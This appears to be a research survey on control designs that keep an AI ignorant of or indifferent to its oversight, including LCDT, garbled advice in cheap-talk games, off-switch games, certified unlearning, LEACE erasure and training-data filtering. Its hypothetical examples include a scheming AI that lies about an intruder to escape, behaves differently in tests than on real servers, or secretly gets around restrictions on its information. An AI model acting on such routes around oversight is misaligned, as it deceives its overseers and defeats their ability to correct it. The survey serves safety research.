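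- **The multi-step plan.** If the agent's fixed guess is that it will do nothing from now on, it cannot plan ahead. If it expects to continue what it starts, it can still carry out long plans, as long as they do not depend on influencing anybody.

LCDT also works only if the agent's model of the world marks people as agents. Hubinger and Shimi concede that if the model represents a person as a collection of mechanical parts, the agent won't cut the causal links from its decision to that person, and may deceive them as readily as an agent without LCDT would. A more capable AI might well model people in this more detailed way.

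### Which survives a more capable AI

Each approach leaves the AI with different knowledge and has its own weak point:

| Approach | What the AI may know | Why it does not act on it | What would undo this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding whether the password works | Everything else | It expects to lose on average | A clue about the password |
| Counterfactual oracle | Everything, though its answers are useful only if it does not know the mode | Answers that people read earn nothing | Concern for anything but the current reward |
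| Boxed agent | Everything, including that the outside world exists | Outside effects come too late to matter | A false belief that they can change its reward |
| Decoupled approval | Everything | Training does not reinforce tampering | Tampering that raises only its own rating |
| LCDT | Everything, though it ignores some of it when deciding | It treats other agents' choices as fixed | A world-model that does not mark people as agents |

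An AI that cares about a hidden effect has a reason to look for clues, and it gets better at finding them as it becomes more capable. In this respect, indifference holds up better than ignorance as capability grows, because an AI that is truly indifferent to the effect has no such reason to look, and learning about the effect by accident would not change what it does.

But greater capability can also expose mistakes in a developer's diagram, because a more capable AI is more likely to find an unnoticed way to change its own reward, as with the Super Mario trick. Indifference also gives the AI no reason to avoid harm. The agent that deletes itself to save disk space gives no weight to what it destroys, even though it isn't hostile to anybody.

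The designs also assume that the developer decides what the AI cares about or how it reasons. Schemers are dangerous because training has given them goals that nobody chose. Not rewarding such an AI for influencing the world will not make it indifferent to the world, and developers do not know how to check that a trained model reasons as LCDT requires. Rewarding a system only for immediate results also does not reliably prevent the lasting objectives that a schemer needs. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* notes that Krueger and colleagues had shown that such rewards do not always remove a system's incentive to influence the future.

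A developer can keep an AI ignorant without choosing its goals. Chen and colleagues' hidden tests work on an AI that wants to escape, even if the developer doesn't know that it does. When an AI's goals are unknown, hiding information may be the only one of the two approaches the developer can use, though it is more likely to fail as the AI improves.

A developer might try to combine ignorance with indifference, as in a counterfactual oracle that doesn't know its mode. But ignorance can undermine indifference. Hubinger and Shimi warn that an AI that plans only for a limited period may still act for the longer term if it is unsure where it is in time.

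Hiding the date from a short-sighted AI can give it a reason to prepare for the future. Suppose an AI runs on Monday and Tuesday and cares only about its reward for the current day. Each day, it can give up 1 point to leave a tool worth 3 points the next day. If it knows the date, it never leaves a tool. Now suppose it cannot tell the days apart and treats its choice as deciding what it does on both. It gives up 1 point today by leaving a tool, but there is a 50% chance that today is Tuesday and it gains 3 points from Monday's tool. It expects a net gain of half a point, so it leaves the tool.

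## Giving the AI less precise information

An AI that advises people often knows more about its subject than they do. A developer can narrow this gap by giving the AI less precise information, so that it still knows the relevant facts exist but is less sure what they are. Economists have proved that this can make a self-interested adviser more honest, but computer scientists have proved that it can also make a helpful AI less willing to wait for permission.

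### What garbling does

Both groups study an operation called garbling. Suppose that a signal s tells the AI something about a fact θ. A garbling replaces s with a new signal s′, chosen at random in a way that depends on s and on nothing else about θ:

P(s′ | θ) = Σ<sub>s</sub> ν(s′ | s) × P(s | θ)

Here ν(s′ | s) is the probability of showing the AI s′ when the original signal was s. If the original signal is the exact load on a server, the developer could merge its values and show only whether the load is above half. The developer could also add noise, for example by reversing that answer one time in five.

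Someone who decides alone can never gain from a less precise signal, because they could add the noise themselves. When two people are involved, a less precise signal can help, because what one of them knows affects how much the other trusts them.

### What a biased adviser can convey

Suppose the company asks the server AI how much computing power the server will need next month, on a scale from 0 to 1 where every value is equally likely. Only the AI knows the answer, θ. The company provides an amount a, and its loss is (a − θ)². The AI's loss is (a − θ − 0.2)², which is lowest when the company provides 0.2 more than the server needs, perhaps because the AI could use the extra to run something of its own. Economists call this cheap talk, because the AI can report any value without the report itself changing its loss, and the company cannot check what it says.

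If the company believed every number it heard, the AI would add 0.2 to the truth. If the company subtracted 0.2, the AI would add 0.4. Precise answers therefore cannot be credible, but vague ones can. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that in every equilibrium of games like this, the adviser in effect reports only which of several intervals the truth lies in. They also showed that, under further assumptions, the listener does better in the most informative equilibrium when the two sides' preferences are closer. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in part of the proof and corrected them, but the theorem stands.)

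Vagueness helps because an AI that wants to exaggerate must then claim a whole interval higher, which may get it more than it wants. When the truth lies exactly on a boundary, the AI has to be indifferent between the two neighbouring answers. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of an MIT course, derives from this condition that the boundaries satisfy

x<sub>n+1</sub> = 2x<sub>n</sub> − x<sub>n−1</sub> + 4b

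where b is the bias. Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. With b = 0.2 the difference is 0.8, so at most two intervals fit, one of length 0.1 and one of length 0.9. The AI can convey only whether the server needs less than 0.1. The company then provides 0.05 or 0.55. If the server needs exactly 0.1, the AI would like 0.3, which is equally far from both.

An interval of length L adds L³/12 to the company's mean squared error, so the total error is (0.1³ + 0.9³)/12, or about 0.061. Without advice, the error would be 1/12, or about 0.083. The AI knows the answer exactly, but its advice removes only about a quarter of the error. Even that reduction is not guaranteed, because there is always another equilibrium in which the AI's messages carry no information and the company ignores them.

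### An adviser who knows less

Suppose the developer lets the AI learn only whether the server will need more or less than 0.5. If the company trusts the AI's report, it provides 0.25 when the AI says "less" and 0.75 when it says "more". An AI that learns "less" expects a need of 0.25 and would like 0.45. Telling the truth gets it 0.2 less than it would like, while lying gets it 0.3 more, so it tells the truth. An AI that learns "more" would like 0.95 and also tells the truth. The company's error falls to 2 × 0.5³/12, or about 0.021.

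*Informational control and organizational design* (Ivanov, 2010) studied a listener who limits how precise the expert's information is without seeing that information. Wouter Dessein had shown in 2002 that if the two sides' preferences are close enough, a listener does better to let a fully informed expert decide than to ask for advice. In the example, an AI in charge would always provide 0.2 too much, for an error of 0.04. Ivanov showed that if the listener can restrict the expert's information, asking for advice is better than letting a fully informed expert decide, as it is in this example.

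When the AI only advises, its average loss is the company's error plus 0.04, so giving it less precise information also reduces its own loss, from about 0.101 to 0.061.

Splitting the range into three parts can work slightly better than splitting it in half. If the AI learns only whether the need is below 0.2, between 0.2 and 0.8, or above 0.8, it is barely willing to tell the truth, and the error is about 0.019. *Dynamic Information Revelation in Cheap Talk* (Ivanov, 2015) explains how the company can do better still by letting the AI learn in stages. The AI first learns whether the need is above 0.99, then whether it is above 0.98, and so on downwards. As soon as the AI reports a "yes", the company stops the tests and provides about that amount.

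If the AI sees a "yes", the amount now on offer is the highest it can still get, so it reports the result truthfully. If it sees a "no", it knows only that the need is lower, and a false "yes" would on average get it more than it wants, so it reports this truthfully too. In the example, this procedure lets the company learn any need above 0.8 as precisely as it likes. If the AI learns from a last test which half of the remaining range the need is in, the company's error falls to about 0.011.

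| Arrangement | Company's mean squared error |
|---|---|
| No advice | 0.083 |
| Fully informed AI advises | 0.061 |
| Fully informed AI decides | 0.040 |
| AI that knows only the half advises | 0.021 |
| AI that learns in stages advises | 0.011 |

### When blurring stops working

This works only if the AI doesn't find out more than the developer intends. Suppose the company believes the AI knows only whether the need is above or below half, but the AI has worked out the exact figure from old invoices. The AI then says "more than half" whenever the need is above 0.3, and the company's error doubles to about 0.041. If the company realises this and stops taking the answers at face value, the cutoff returns to 0.1. Ivanov's staged tests are more robust in one respect, since they still work if the AI already knows whether the true value is above or below some level.

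The developer also has to know roughly how biased the AI is. The two amounts the company might provide are 0.5 apart, and the AI tells the truth only if this gap is at least twice its bias. With a bias of 0.3, it would say "more than half" every time, and no other way of blurring its information would make it honest. In *Friend or Foe*, a designer who does not know whether an AI is aligned can also blur or withhold the AI's information. A misaligned AI in that model has to make each recommendation as often as an aligned AI would. For example, if the designer knows that a third of the population needs treatment, the AI can pick the wrong third but cannot recommend treatment for everybody.

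The AI in the example wants more computing power when the server needs more, as the company does. An adviser without this shared response to the facts may be useless however little it knows. Lyu and Suen (2022), in *Information Design in Cheap Talk*, study an adviser who publicly chooses how much to learn, sees the result in private and then says whatever it likes. With two possible states, 0 and 1, they define the adviser's marginal incentive for an action a as

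m(a) = u(a, 1) − u(a, 0)

which is how much more the action is worth to the adviser in state 1. If the adviser's marginal incentives rank the actions in the opposite order to the listener's, no information can pass between them. This is so even if the two sides agree completely about what to do in one of the states.

Suppose the company asks the AI whether an intruder has broken into the server. If there is no intruder, both want to leave the server on. If there is one, the company wants to shut the server down, but the AI wants it left on even more, because it could escape through the same security hole. The AI will therefore say there is no intruder, whatever it has learned. An AI that wants its developer to deploy it whether or not it is safe is just as uninformative about its own safety, and giving it less precise information does not help.

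Blurring also increases the company's error if the AI would have been honest anyway. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which tests language models as biased advisers, cites laboratory studies in which people often told the listener more than the theory predicts. It raises the possibility that models trained to follow instructions do the same. If the server AI always told the truth, letting it know only which half the need was in would raise the company's error from 0 to 0.021.

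How precise the AI's information should be may depend on what the developer wants to find out. *Information control in reputational cheap talk* (Anbarci, Ghosh and Roy, 2017) models an evaluator who judges an expert's talent from a prediction, and an expert who wants to look talented. The evaluator should make the expert's information less precise when the outcome is hard to guess in advance, and more precise when it is easy. Measuring talent goes together with getting truthful advice only in the hard tasks.

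### The art dealer

Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2024), in *Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions*, show how to find the best blur when the listener has only two options. In their example, a dealer offers a collector a work that is equally likely to be an original, a convincing fake or an obvious fake. The collector cannot tell which, and a sale has these payoffs:

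| Type of work | Dealer | Collector |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 |
| Convincing fake | 1 | −5 |
| Obvious fake | −5 | −5 |

The dealer loses by selling an obvious fake because the sale will probably damage her reputation later. If she can tell all three types apart, she will call a convincing fake an original whenever the collector would believe her. The collector therefore never buys, and both get a payoff of 0.

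Now suppose she knows whether a work is a fake but not how good a fake it is. Selling a fake is then worth (1 − 5)/2 = −2 to her on average, so she admits when a work is a fake. The collector buys only originals, and each side gets 1/3 on average.

The best blur needs only two signals, one for each option. Arieli and colleagues find the best one for the listener as follows:

1. Start with signals that always recommend what the listener would want.
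2. Check whether the adviser would pass on both signals truthfully. If so, stop.
3. If not, take the states where the two sides disagree and switch them one at a time to the recommendation that the adviser prefers. Begin with the states where this costs the listener least for each unit that the adviser gains.
4. Stop as soon as the adviser is willing to be truthful, which may mean switching the last state only some of the time.
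5. Check that the listener still gains by following the advice. If not, no blur helps.

The procedure takes a number of steps proportional to k log k for k states, so it is fast even for long lists. In the dealer's case it stops at step 2. Suppose instead that the dealer loses only 0.5 by selling an obvious fake, and that the collector loses 1.5 by buying any fake. The dealer would now gain 0.25 on average by selling a fake of unknown quality, so she would lie. The procedure labels half of the convincing fakes as originals. Selling the remaining fakes then gains her nothing on average, so she is willing to admit that they are fakes. The collector buys some fakes but still gains 1/12 on average, and the dealer gains 1/2. Both would get 0 if the dealer were fully informed.

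Arieli and colleagues also prove that, when the listener has two options, giving the adviser less precise information does not make the listener worse off if it makes the adviser strictly better off. If the listener already follows a fully informed adviser, the adviser gets what it wants in every state, so less precise information cannot help it. The adviser therefore gains only when the change persuades a listener who would otherwise have ignored it, and the listener follows the advice only if that is at least as good as ignoring it.

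An AI might therefore willingly accept such a restriction, but it would have a reason to secretly get around it. If a dealer secretly learns to spot convincing fakes while the collector still believes she is not an expert, her payoff doubles to 2/3. The collector's payoff falls from 1/3 to −4/3, well below the 0 he would get from a dealer he knew to be an expert.

Consulting several copies of an AI may not remove the need to blur their information. With three or more fully informed advisers, there is an equilibrium in which all tell the truth and the listener follows the majority, since no single adviser can change the outcome. But copies of one AI are likely to make the same choice, and if they all lie, a listener who follows the majority will be deceived.

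### An AI that can act without asking

The advisers discussed so far could only talk, but the AI in the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, can also act. It can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person either approve the plan or switch the AI off. The AI's goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, but it is unsure what they are. Because the person knows them, the AI never does worse by waiting than by acting at once or switching itself off.

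That conclusion assumes that the person knows everything the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and let each side see only part of the situation. They look for the pair of strategies with the highest expected payoff for both. In one of their examples, an AI has some code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code is of a legacy or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth the following to both of them:

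| User's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits for approval, the user has to decide without knowing the type of code. She refuses on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and approves on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The payoff is higher if the AI runs legacy code immediately and waits only with modern code. The user then knows that any code awaiting approval is modern, and she still approves it only on version 2.0. The expected payoff becomes (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. This is the best policy for the user, and under it the AI bypasses her half the time, even though it shares her goals and she makes no mistakes.

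Proposition 4.3 shows that if the AI's observations tell it nothing about the situation beyond what the person's observations already reveal, there is a best strategy in which the AI always waits. If the person's observations add nothing to the AI's, there is a best strategy in which the AI never waits. A developer might conclude that an AI will wait more often the less it knows.

### When a less informed AI asks less

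Proposition 4.11 shows that this conclusion is false. Garber and colleagues prove it with an assistant that offers to fix all the bugs in a program but sometimes adds new ones. The programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, which only she knows. There are equally likely to be few, some or many bugs, which only the assistant can see. Attempting the fix is worth:

| Programmer | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
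|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | 2 |

An assistant that can tell all three cases apart fixes the bugs without asking when there are many, since both novices and experts want that. In the other two cases it asks, and novices say yes while experts say no, so every decision is right.

Now suppose that the developer merges "some" and "many" into one signal. If the assistant always asked, experts would refuse every time and lose the benefit of having many bugs fixed. It is better for the assistant to go ahead whenever there are more than a few bugs, at the price of sometimes annoying an expert who has only some. The table adds the case where it sees nothing at all, to which Proposition 4.3 applies:

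| What the assistant can see | How often it asks | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Few, some or many bugs | 2/3 of the time | 11/6 |
| Few bugs, or more than a few | 1/3 of the time | 5/3 |
| Nothing | Always | 3/2 |

As the AI gets less information, it asks less at first and then more. The payoff falls at each step, consistent with a theorem Garber and colleagues adapt from earlier work, which states that garbling information, or making it less precise, cannot raise the best achievable payoff in these games. The theorem applies only if the developer garbles each side's information separately, or coordinates the garbling only through a random event unrelated to the facts. If the developer instead combined both sides' data into a vaguer summary and showed it to the person, she might learn something about the AI's observations that she could not have seen herself.

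Garber and colleagues show that the same thing happens in this example even if the programmer judges each request only by what she sees herself, without concluding anything from the fact that the assistant asked. Giving the person more information is not a reliable remedy. In a variant of the file-deletion game, the AI always asks when the user knows only the first digit of her version number, but asks half the time when she knows the whole number.

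Letting the AI talk solves the problem only if it can say enough. If the AI in the file-deletion game could tell the user which type of code it had, it could always wait, she would make every decision correctly, and the payoff would rise to 2. But Garber and colleagues also construct a game in which an AI that can observe three different things always waits if it cannot send messages. With two possible messages it waits as rarely as one likes, and with three it can always wait again. (With the payoffs they give, always waiting is equally good when there are two messages, but a small change to one payoff breaks the tie.)

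These results assume that asking carries no penalty and happens only once. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to a series of situations and lets the person choose whether to check a request or trust the AI. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), the person and the AI each have private information, and asking and checking each carry a penalty. A request that leads to a correction then helps only if the correction is worth more than the two penalties combined.

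### Why the two theories do not conflict

The server AI needs blurred information to be honest only because its interests differ from the company's. With no bias, it could report the exact need and the company could believe it, so blurring would only lose information. The bug-fixing assistant has no reason to lie. It goes ahead without asking because it cannot pass on what it sees and can use that knowledge only by choosing when to ask. Blurring its view makes it worse at choosing. If it could describe the bugs in full, it could always ask, and there would again be no reason to blur its view.

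The two theories also measure different things. The developer wants accurate reports from the adviser, which cannot act. The assistant can act, and the developer wants it to wait for permission, but the strategy with the highest payoff for both sides may not include waiting. Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff in their model may leave out some of what people care about. If so, a developer could reasonably accept a lower payoff for an AI that asks more.

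Neither theory covers an AI that has its own interests and can act on them. Simple changes to the examples show that blurring its information could then help or harm. If the dealer could force a sale and recognise convincing fakes, she would sell them along with the originals, and the collector's average payoff would be −4/3. If she could force a sale but not judge the quality of a fake, she would sell only originals, and he would get 1/3.

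In the file-deletion game, suppose that the AI gets an extra payoff of 2 whenever the code runs. If it knows the type of code, it still asks before running modern code, and the user still gets 7/4. If it does not know the type, running the code at once is worth 2.5 to it and asking is worth 2, so it never asks, and the user's payoff falls to 1/2. Proposition 4.3, which says that an AI with no information of its own can always wait, does not apply here because it assumes shared goals.

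Both theories also treat each decision separately. A schemer might give an accurate report today to earn trust that it can abuse later, and it would do so whether or not the developer had made its information less precise. The imprecise information in these models is about servers, bugs and works of art, and the AI still knows who will receive its answer and what they will do with it.

Finally, both theories assume that the AI has no other source for the information the developer has blurred. This is easiest to arrange for new facts that reach the AI only through the developer, such as next month's load on a server. A language model has already learned much from its training data, and blurring its later inputs does not remove that knowledge.

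## Removing knowledge from a model and keeping it out

A language model is trained on a large amount of text before anyone checks what it has learned. A developer who wants to keep the server AI from learning that the company reads its logs could delete the relevant text before training or try to remove the knowledge afterward. Researchers have proved theorems about removing knowledge and run large experiments on deleting training text, mostly to protect privacy or to keep models from helping to make weapons.

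### Forgetting listed documents

Machine unlearning is largely a response to privacy law. When somebody asks a company to delete her data, a model trained on that data may still contain traces of it. Retraining the model without the data would remove them, but this is usually too expensive. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, define what a cheaper method has to achieve. Let D be the training data, x the item to remove, A the training procedure and M the removal procedure. M achieves ε-certified removal if, for every set T of possible models,

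e<sup>−ε</sup> ≤ P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) / P(A(D without x) ∈ T) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup>

The numerator is the chance that training on everything and then removing x produces a model in T, and the denominator is the chance that training without x from the start does. With ε = 0.1, the two chances are always within about 10% of each other, so someone who initially thinks both histories are equally likely can't become more than 52.5% confident in either, however closely they inspect the model. A looser version of the definition lets the bound fail with a small probability δ.

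Guo and colleagues explain why it isn't enough for the two models to have similar parameters. Some models give a feature a non-zero weight only if a particular record was in the data. A removal method that shrinks this weight almost to zero still reveals that the record was there. They therefore add noise during training to hide any trace the removal leaves. Their theorems cover linear models with a convex loss, meaning roughly that training has a single best solution and can't get stuck at a worse one.

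Neural networks have non-convex losses, which *SoK* (2026), a survey of unlearning, calls a key barrier to certified methods. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) says its theorems should extend to some non-convex losses, but leaves open whether transformers, the networks behind language models, meet the required conditions.

*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that avoids such conditions. The method first shrinks the model's parameters if their overall size exceeds a limit. It then continues training on the remaining data, limiting the size of every update and adding random noise to every parameter at each step. The noise gradually hides what the model learned from the deleted data, while the training repairs the damage to the model's other knowledge. The proof applies to any neural network, and the method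 did better than earlier ones in the paper's experiments.

The noise is a serious obstacle for a large model, however. Let C<sub>0</sub> be the limit on the model's size, C<sub>1</sub> the limit on each update, γ the learning rate and T the number of steps. In the simplest version of the theorem, the noise on each parameter has variance

σ² = 9 log(1/δ) × (C<sub>0</sub> + C<sub>1</sub>γT)² / (ε²T)

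With ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and 10,000 steps, σ is at least a tenth of C<sub>0</sub>. In a model with a billion parameters, the noise from a single step would be more than 3,000 times as large as the whole model. Under this formula, certified unlearning would probably destroy most of what a large language model knows, though Koloskova and colleagues also derive a tighter formula.

Even a perfect method would not make the server AI ignorant of its overseers. Retraining from scratch satisfies the definition with ε = 0, but the definition only compares the edited model with one that never saw the listed documents. Suppose 200 documents mention that the company reads its logs, and the developer finds 190 of them. Certified removal then produces a model like one trained with the other ten still in its data, and those ten may be enough for it to learn that the company reads the logs.

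*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) includes this limit by defining unlearning as removing only the information in the deleted data that isn't also in the retained data. Koloskova and colleagues also distinguish their task from concept unlearning, which tries to remove a whole topic from a language model, usually without a formal guarantee.

### What the remaining documents reveal

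Even if the developer finds all 200 documents, deleting them might not remove the knowledge. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes observed information, which appears literally in the training data, from latent information, which a model can derive from the data. Latent information ranges from simple deductions to complex patterns that combine many sources. Deleting a document removes the observed information in it, but a model may be able to derive the same fact from the documents that remain.

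Weak hints can add up to strong evidence. Suppose 20 of the remaining documents, such as invoices for log storage, are each 1.5 times as likely to exist if the company reads its logs as if it doesn't. A filter wouldn't flag any of them. But an AI that starts out 1% confident that the company reads its logs, and treats the hints as independent, should end up about 97% confident, because together the hints multiply the odds by 1.5<sup>20</sup>, which is more than 3,000.

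Language models can make some inferences of this kind. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether models could recover a fact from evidence spread over many training documents. In one task, a model trained on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities could identify the city as Paris and answer further questions about it. Models trained only on the results of individual coin tosses could determine whether the coin was biased. Others, trained only on pairs of inputs and outputs of a function, could write its definition and calculate inverses.

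The models in the Paris task wrote no reasoning before answering. Owain Evans hoped that developers could read a model's reasoning to catch it recognising that a planted belief was false, but this offers no protection if the model makes the inference during training. Another 2024 paper, *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, is more sceptical that models can make such inferences. Both papers tested models much weaker than today's, so neither shows the limit of what a current model could infer.

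### Erasing a concept from the activations

A developer could instead look for the knowledge inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) notes that such probes can distinguish contexts that look like evaluations from those that look like real use. If a probe can find this information, perhaps the developer can remove it.

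*LEACE* (2023) gives an exact method for removing what linear probes can find. Let X be the activations and Z a label, here "test" or "real". X linearly guards Z if no linear predictor can predict Z from X better than a constant guess can, judged by any convex loss (a family that includes the standard measures used to train probes). The paper proves that this holds exactly when the average activations are the same for both labels:

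E[X | test] = E[X | real]

One half of the proof takes a few lines. With a convex loss, a predictor's average loss on tests is at least the loss from always giving its average prediction for tests, and the same holds for real tasks. A linear predictor's average prediction depends only on the average activations, so if those are equal for tests and real tasks, its average prediction is too. The predictor therefore does no better than always guessing that average.

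The method makes the two averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible, measured by the average squared change. When there are only two labels, its formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − d × [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

Here x is one set of activations, μ is the overall average, d is the difference between the two labels' averages, and Σ describes how the activations vary together. The formula estimates how far x lies from the average in the direction that separates tests from real tasks, and subtracts that amount. Later layers could rebuild the information from what is left, so the paper also applies the method at every layer in turn, a procedure called concept scrubbing.

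An activation can have the same average in tests and on real servers even if the AI behaves very differently in the two settings. Suppose one of the server AI's final activations is a score, and the AI uses the password whenever the score is above zero. In tests, the score is always −1. On half of real servers it is 9, and on the other half it is −11. The average is −1 in both settings, so the method doesn't change the score, and a linear probe trained on the score would learn to ignore it. But the AI never uses the password in tests and uses it on half of real servers.

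*LEACE* acknowledges that its argument holds only if the probes are expressive enough compared with the model. It relies on evidence that neural networks represent many features linearly. That evidence makes linear erasure a reasonable tool, but the theorem still doesn't prove that the model is ignorant. The developer also needs activations labelled "test" and "real" to calculate the averages, and a new kind of test may have different averages. Hiding whether anyone reads the logs would take a separate set of labels.

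A model can therefore meet either guarantee and still know it is overseen. It could learn this from documents other than those removed by certified unlearning, or compute it in a non-linear way that linear erasure doesn't prevent.

### What a capable agent has to learn

An AI might also need the hidden knowledge for its work. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent able to pursue a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment responds to its actions. They describe the environment by transition probabilities, where P is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state, such as the chance that a restart command brings a crashed server back up.

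A goal in their theorem is a sequence of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth. The agent must handle every goal up to some depth n, starting from any possible initial state, and must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Anyone who can observe which actions such an agent chooses for different goals can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with

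|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The proof works by giving the agent choices. Suppose somebody wants to know how often the restart command works. They could ask the agent to aim for either at most 60 successes in 100 attempts or more than 60, and have it show its choice by its first action. A competent agent will choose the more likely outcome. The questioner can repeat this with other thresholds to find where the agent switches, which reveals roughly how often it expects the command to work.

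The table shows the largest possible error for a few cases:

| True probability | Goal depth, n | Shortfall from the best agent, δ | Largest error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 101 | 10% | 7.5 |
| 50% | 1,001 | 10% | 2.4 |
| 50% | 1,001 | 90% | 7.1 |
| 0.1% | 101 | 10% | 0.47 |

Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one must have learned a fairly accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. But the agent may still be ignorant of rare events. In the last row, the theorem allows an error almost five times the true probability, so the agent may not have learned that the event ever happens. If the company reads one log in a thousand, the theorem rules out this ignorance only when the agent can handle goals with more than about 2,200 sub-goals.

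Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The procedure still recovered the environment's transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to pursue longer goals.

A second theorem covers agents that pursue only goals they must achieve with their next action. Even if such an agent is optimal, its choices need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities, because the same policy can be optimal whatever those probabilities are. Short-sighted agents may therefore be easier to keep ignorant, though the theorem does not prove that they are ignorant.

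The main theorem has important gaps when applied to the server AI. It assumes that the environment is finite and unchanging, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. Permanent shutdown violates the last condition, so the theorem doesn't show that an AI must know what would get it shut down for good. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment, but an AI that cannot tell a test from real use sees only part of it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents with a partial view and to less general agents. Even so, an AI could not tell from a model of how servers respond whether a coin toss had put it on a real server.

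The proof also assumes that the agent is good at goals that involve the transition in question. An AI that maintains servers well but is very bad at influencing the people who read its logs may have no model of those people. If its work includes getting approvals from them, a developer should expect it to learn how they react. Richens and colleagues add that the theorem proves only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

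### Limiting what the AI works out

Withholding data does not stop an AI from deriving facts by reasoning. A developer might therefore limit its reasoning by allowing any computation except what would help it predict people.

Suppose that the AI has to ask an overseer program before it runs any large computation X. The overseer keeps a list K of all the results so far and is at least as good at prediction as the AI is. Let H be the way a human would respond to the AI's proposals. The overseer compares two predictions:

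P(H | K) and P(H | K and the result of X)

The overseer blocks a computation if the result would make its own prediction of the human much more precise. Otherwise, the AI may run the computation and add the result to K. The argument for safety is that the overseer predicts the human better than the AI does, so if the AI could predict him well enough to manipulate him, the overseer could too. But the overseer has blocked every computation that would have made such precise prediction possible.

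The restriction also blocks useful work. Suppose the human wants a cure for cancer and will approve any plan that clearly describes one. A computation that finds such a plan also reveals something the human would approve, which is information about H. The same is true of nearly every problem that people want solved. Even a better method for inverting matrices might help to predict people, among many other uses. Kumar and Garrabrant met the same difficulty when looking for useful tasks that reveal nothing about people, and limiting a model's computation instead of its data does not remove it.

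A developer could relax the rule and let the AI learn how the human responds to some proposals but not others. The AI could then search among the permitted proposals for a manipulative one.

The restriction may also fail to keep the AI ignorant:

- **Vetoes are informative.** When the overseer blocks a computation, the AI learns that the result would have helped to predict the human.
- **Old results can become dangerous.** As K grows, the overseer needs more time to read it. With more time to think, results that once seemed to have nothing to do with the human may turn out to reveal a lot.
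- **The overseer may know too much.** If it can already predict the human perfectly, no result can improve its prediction, so it approves everything.
- **A computation may be an agent.** The AI could run a program that is itself highly intelligent and searches for mistakes in the overseer's predictions.

How the overseer measures information also matters. Suppose the human answers either "yes", or "no" with a reason. At first, the AI considers both answers equally likely and, if the answer is "no", two reasons equally likely, so its total uncertainty is 1.5 bits. Later, it becomes certain that the answer is "no" but considers eight reasons equally likely, so its total uncertainty is 3 bits. An overseer that measured total uncertainty would conclude that the AI knew less than before, although it now knows the answer.

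Nobody has turned this idea into a theorem. Such a theorem would need a predictor with strong guarantees about facts that follow logically from its information but that it has not yet computed. Even with one, an AI could do great harm without predicting anybody, for example by destroying things.

### Filtering biology out of the training data

Filtering is less ambitious, and researchers have tested it on a fairly large scale. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to test whether filtering could keep them ignorant of biology relevant to weapons. Each was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They had another language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject, and flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. The strong filter deleted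 every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. A weaker version used a second model to keep some harmless flagged documents in the data for the last phase of training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues had to fix the test before they could use it to check whether the models were ignorant. Each question had four possible answers, and always picking the longest would have scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a version in which the model judged each answer separately. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and on tests of unrelated knowledge they did about as well as the unfiltered model. A developer who wanted to show that an AI knew nothing about its oversight would need to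 design the test just as carefully.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 305 million tokens of the missing kind of text, in 10,000 steps. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that alters a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. The filtered models resisted this retraining best in all but one comparison. O'Brien and colleagues report that earlier methods for suppressing knowledge in a finished model typically fail within several hundred steps.

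Even training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not bring back any knowledge in the filtered models. If a developer had only suppressed what the server AI knows about oversight, a routine update on unrelated text might unintentionally restore it, possibly without anyone noticing.

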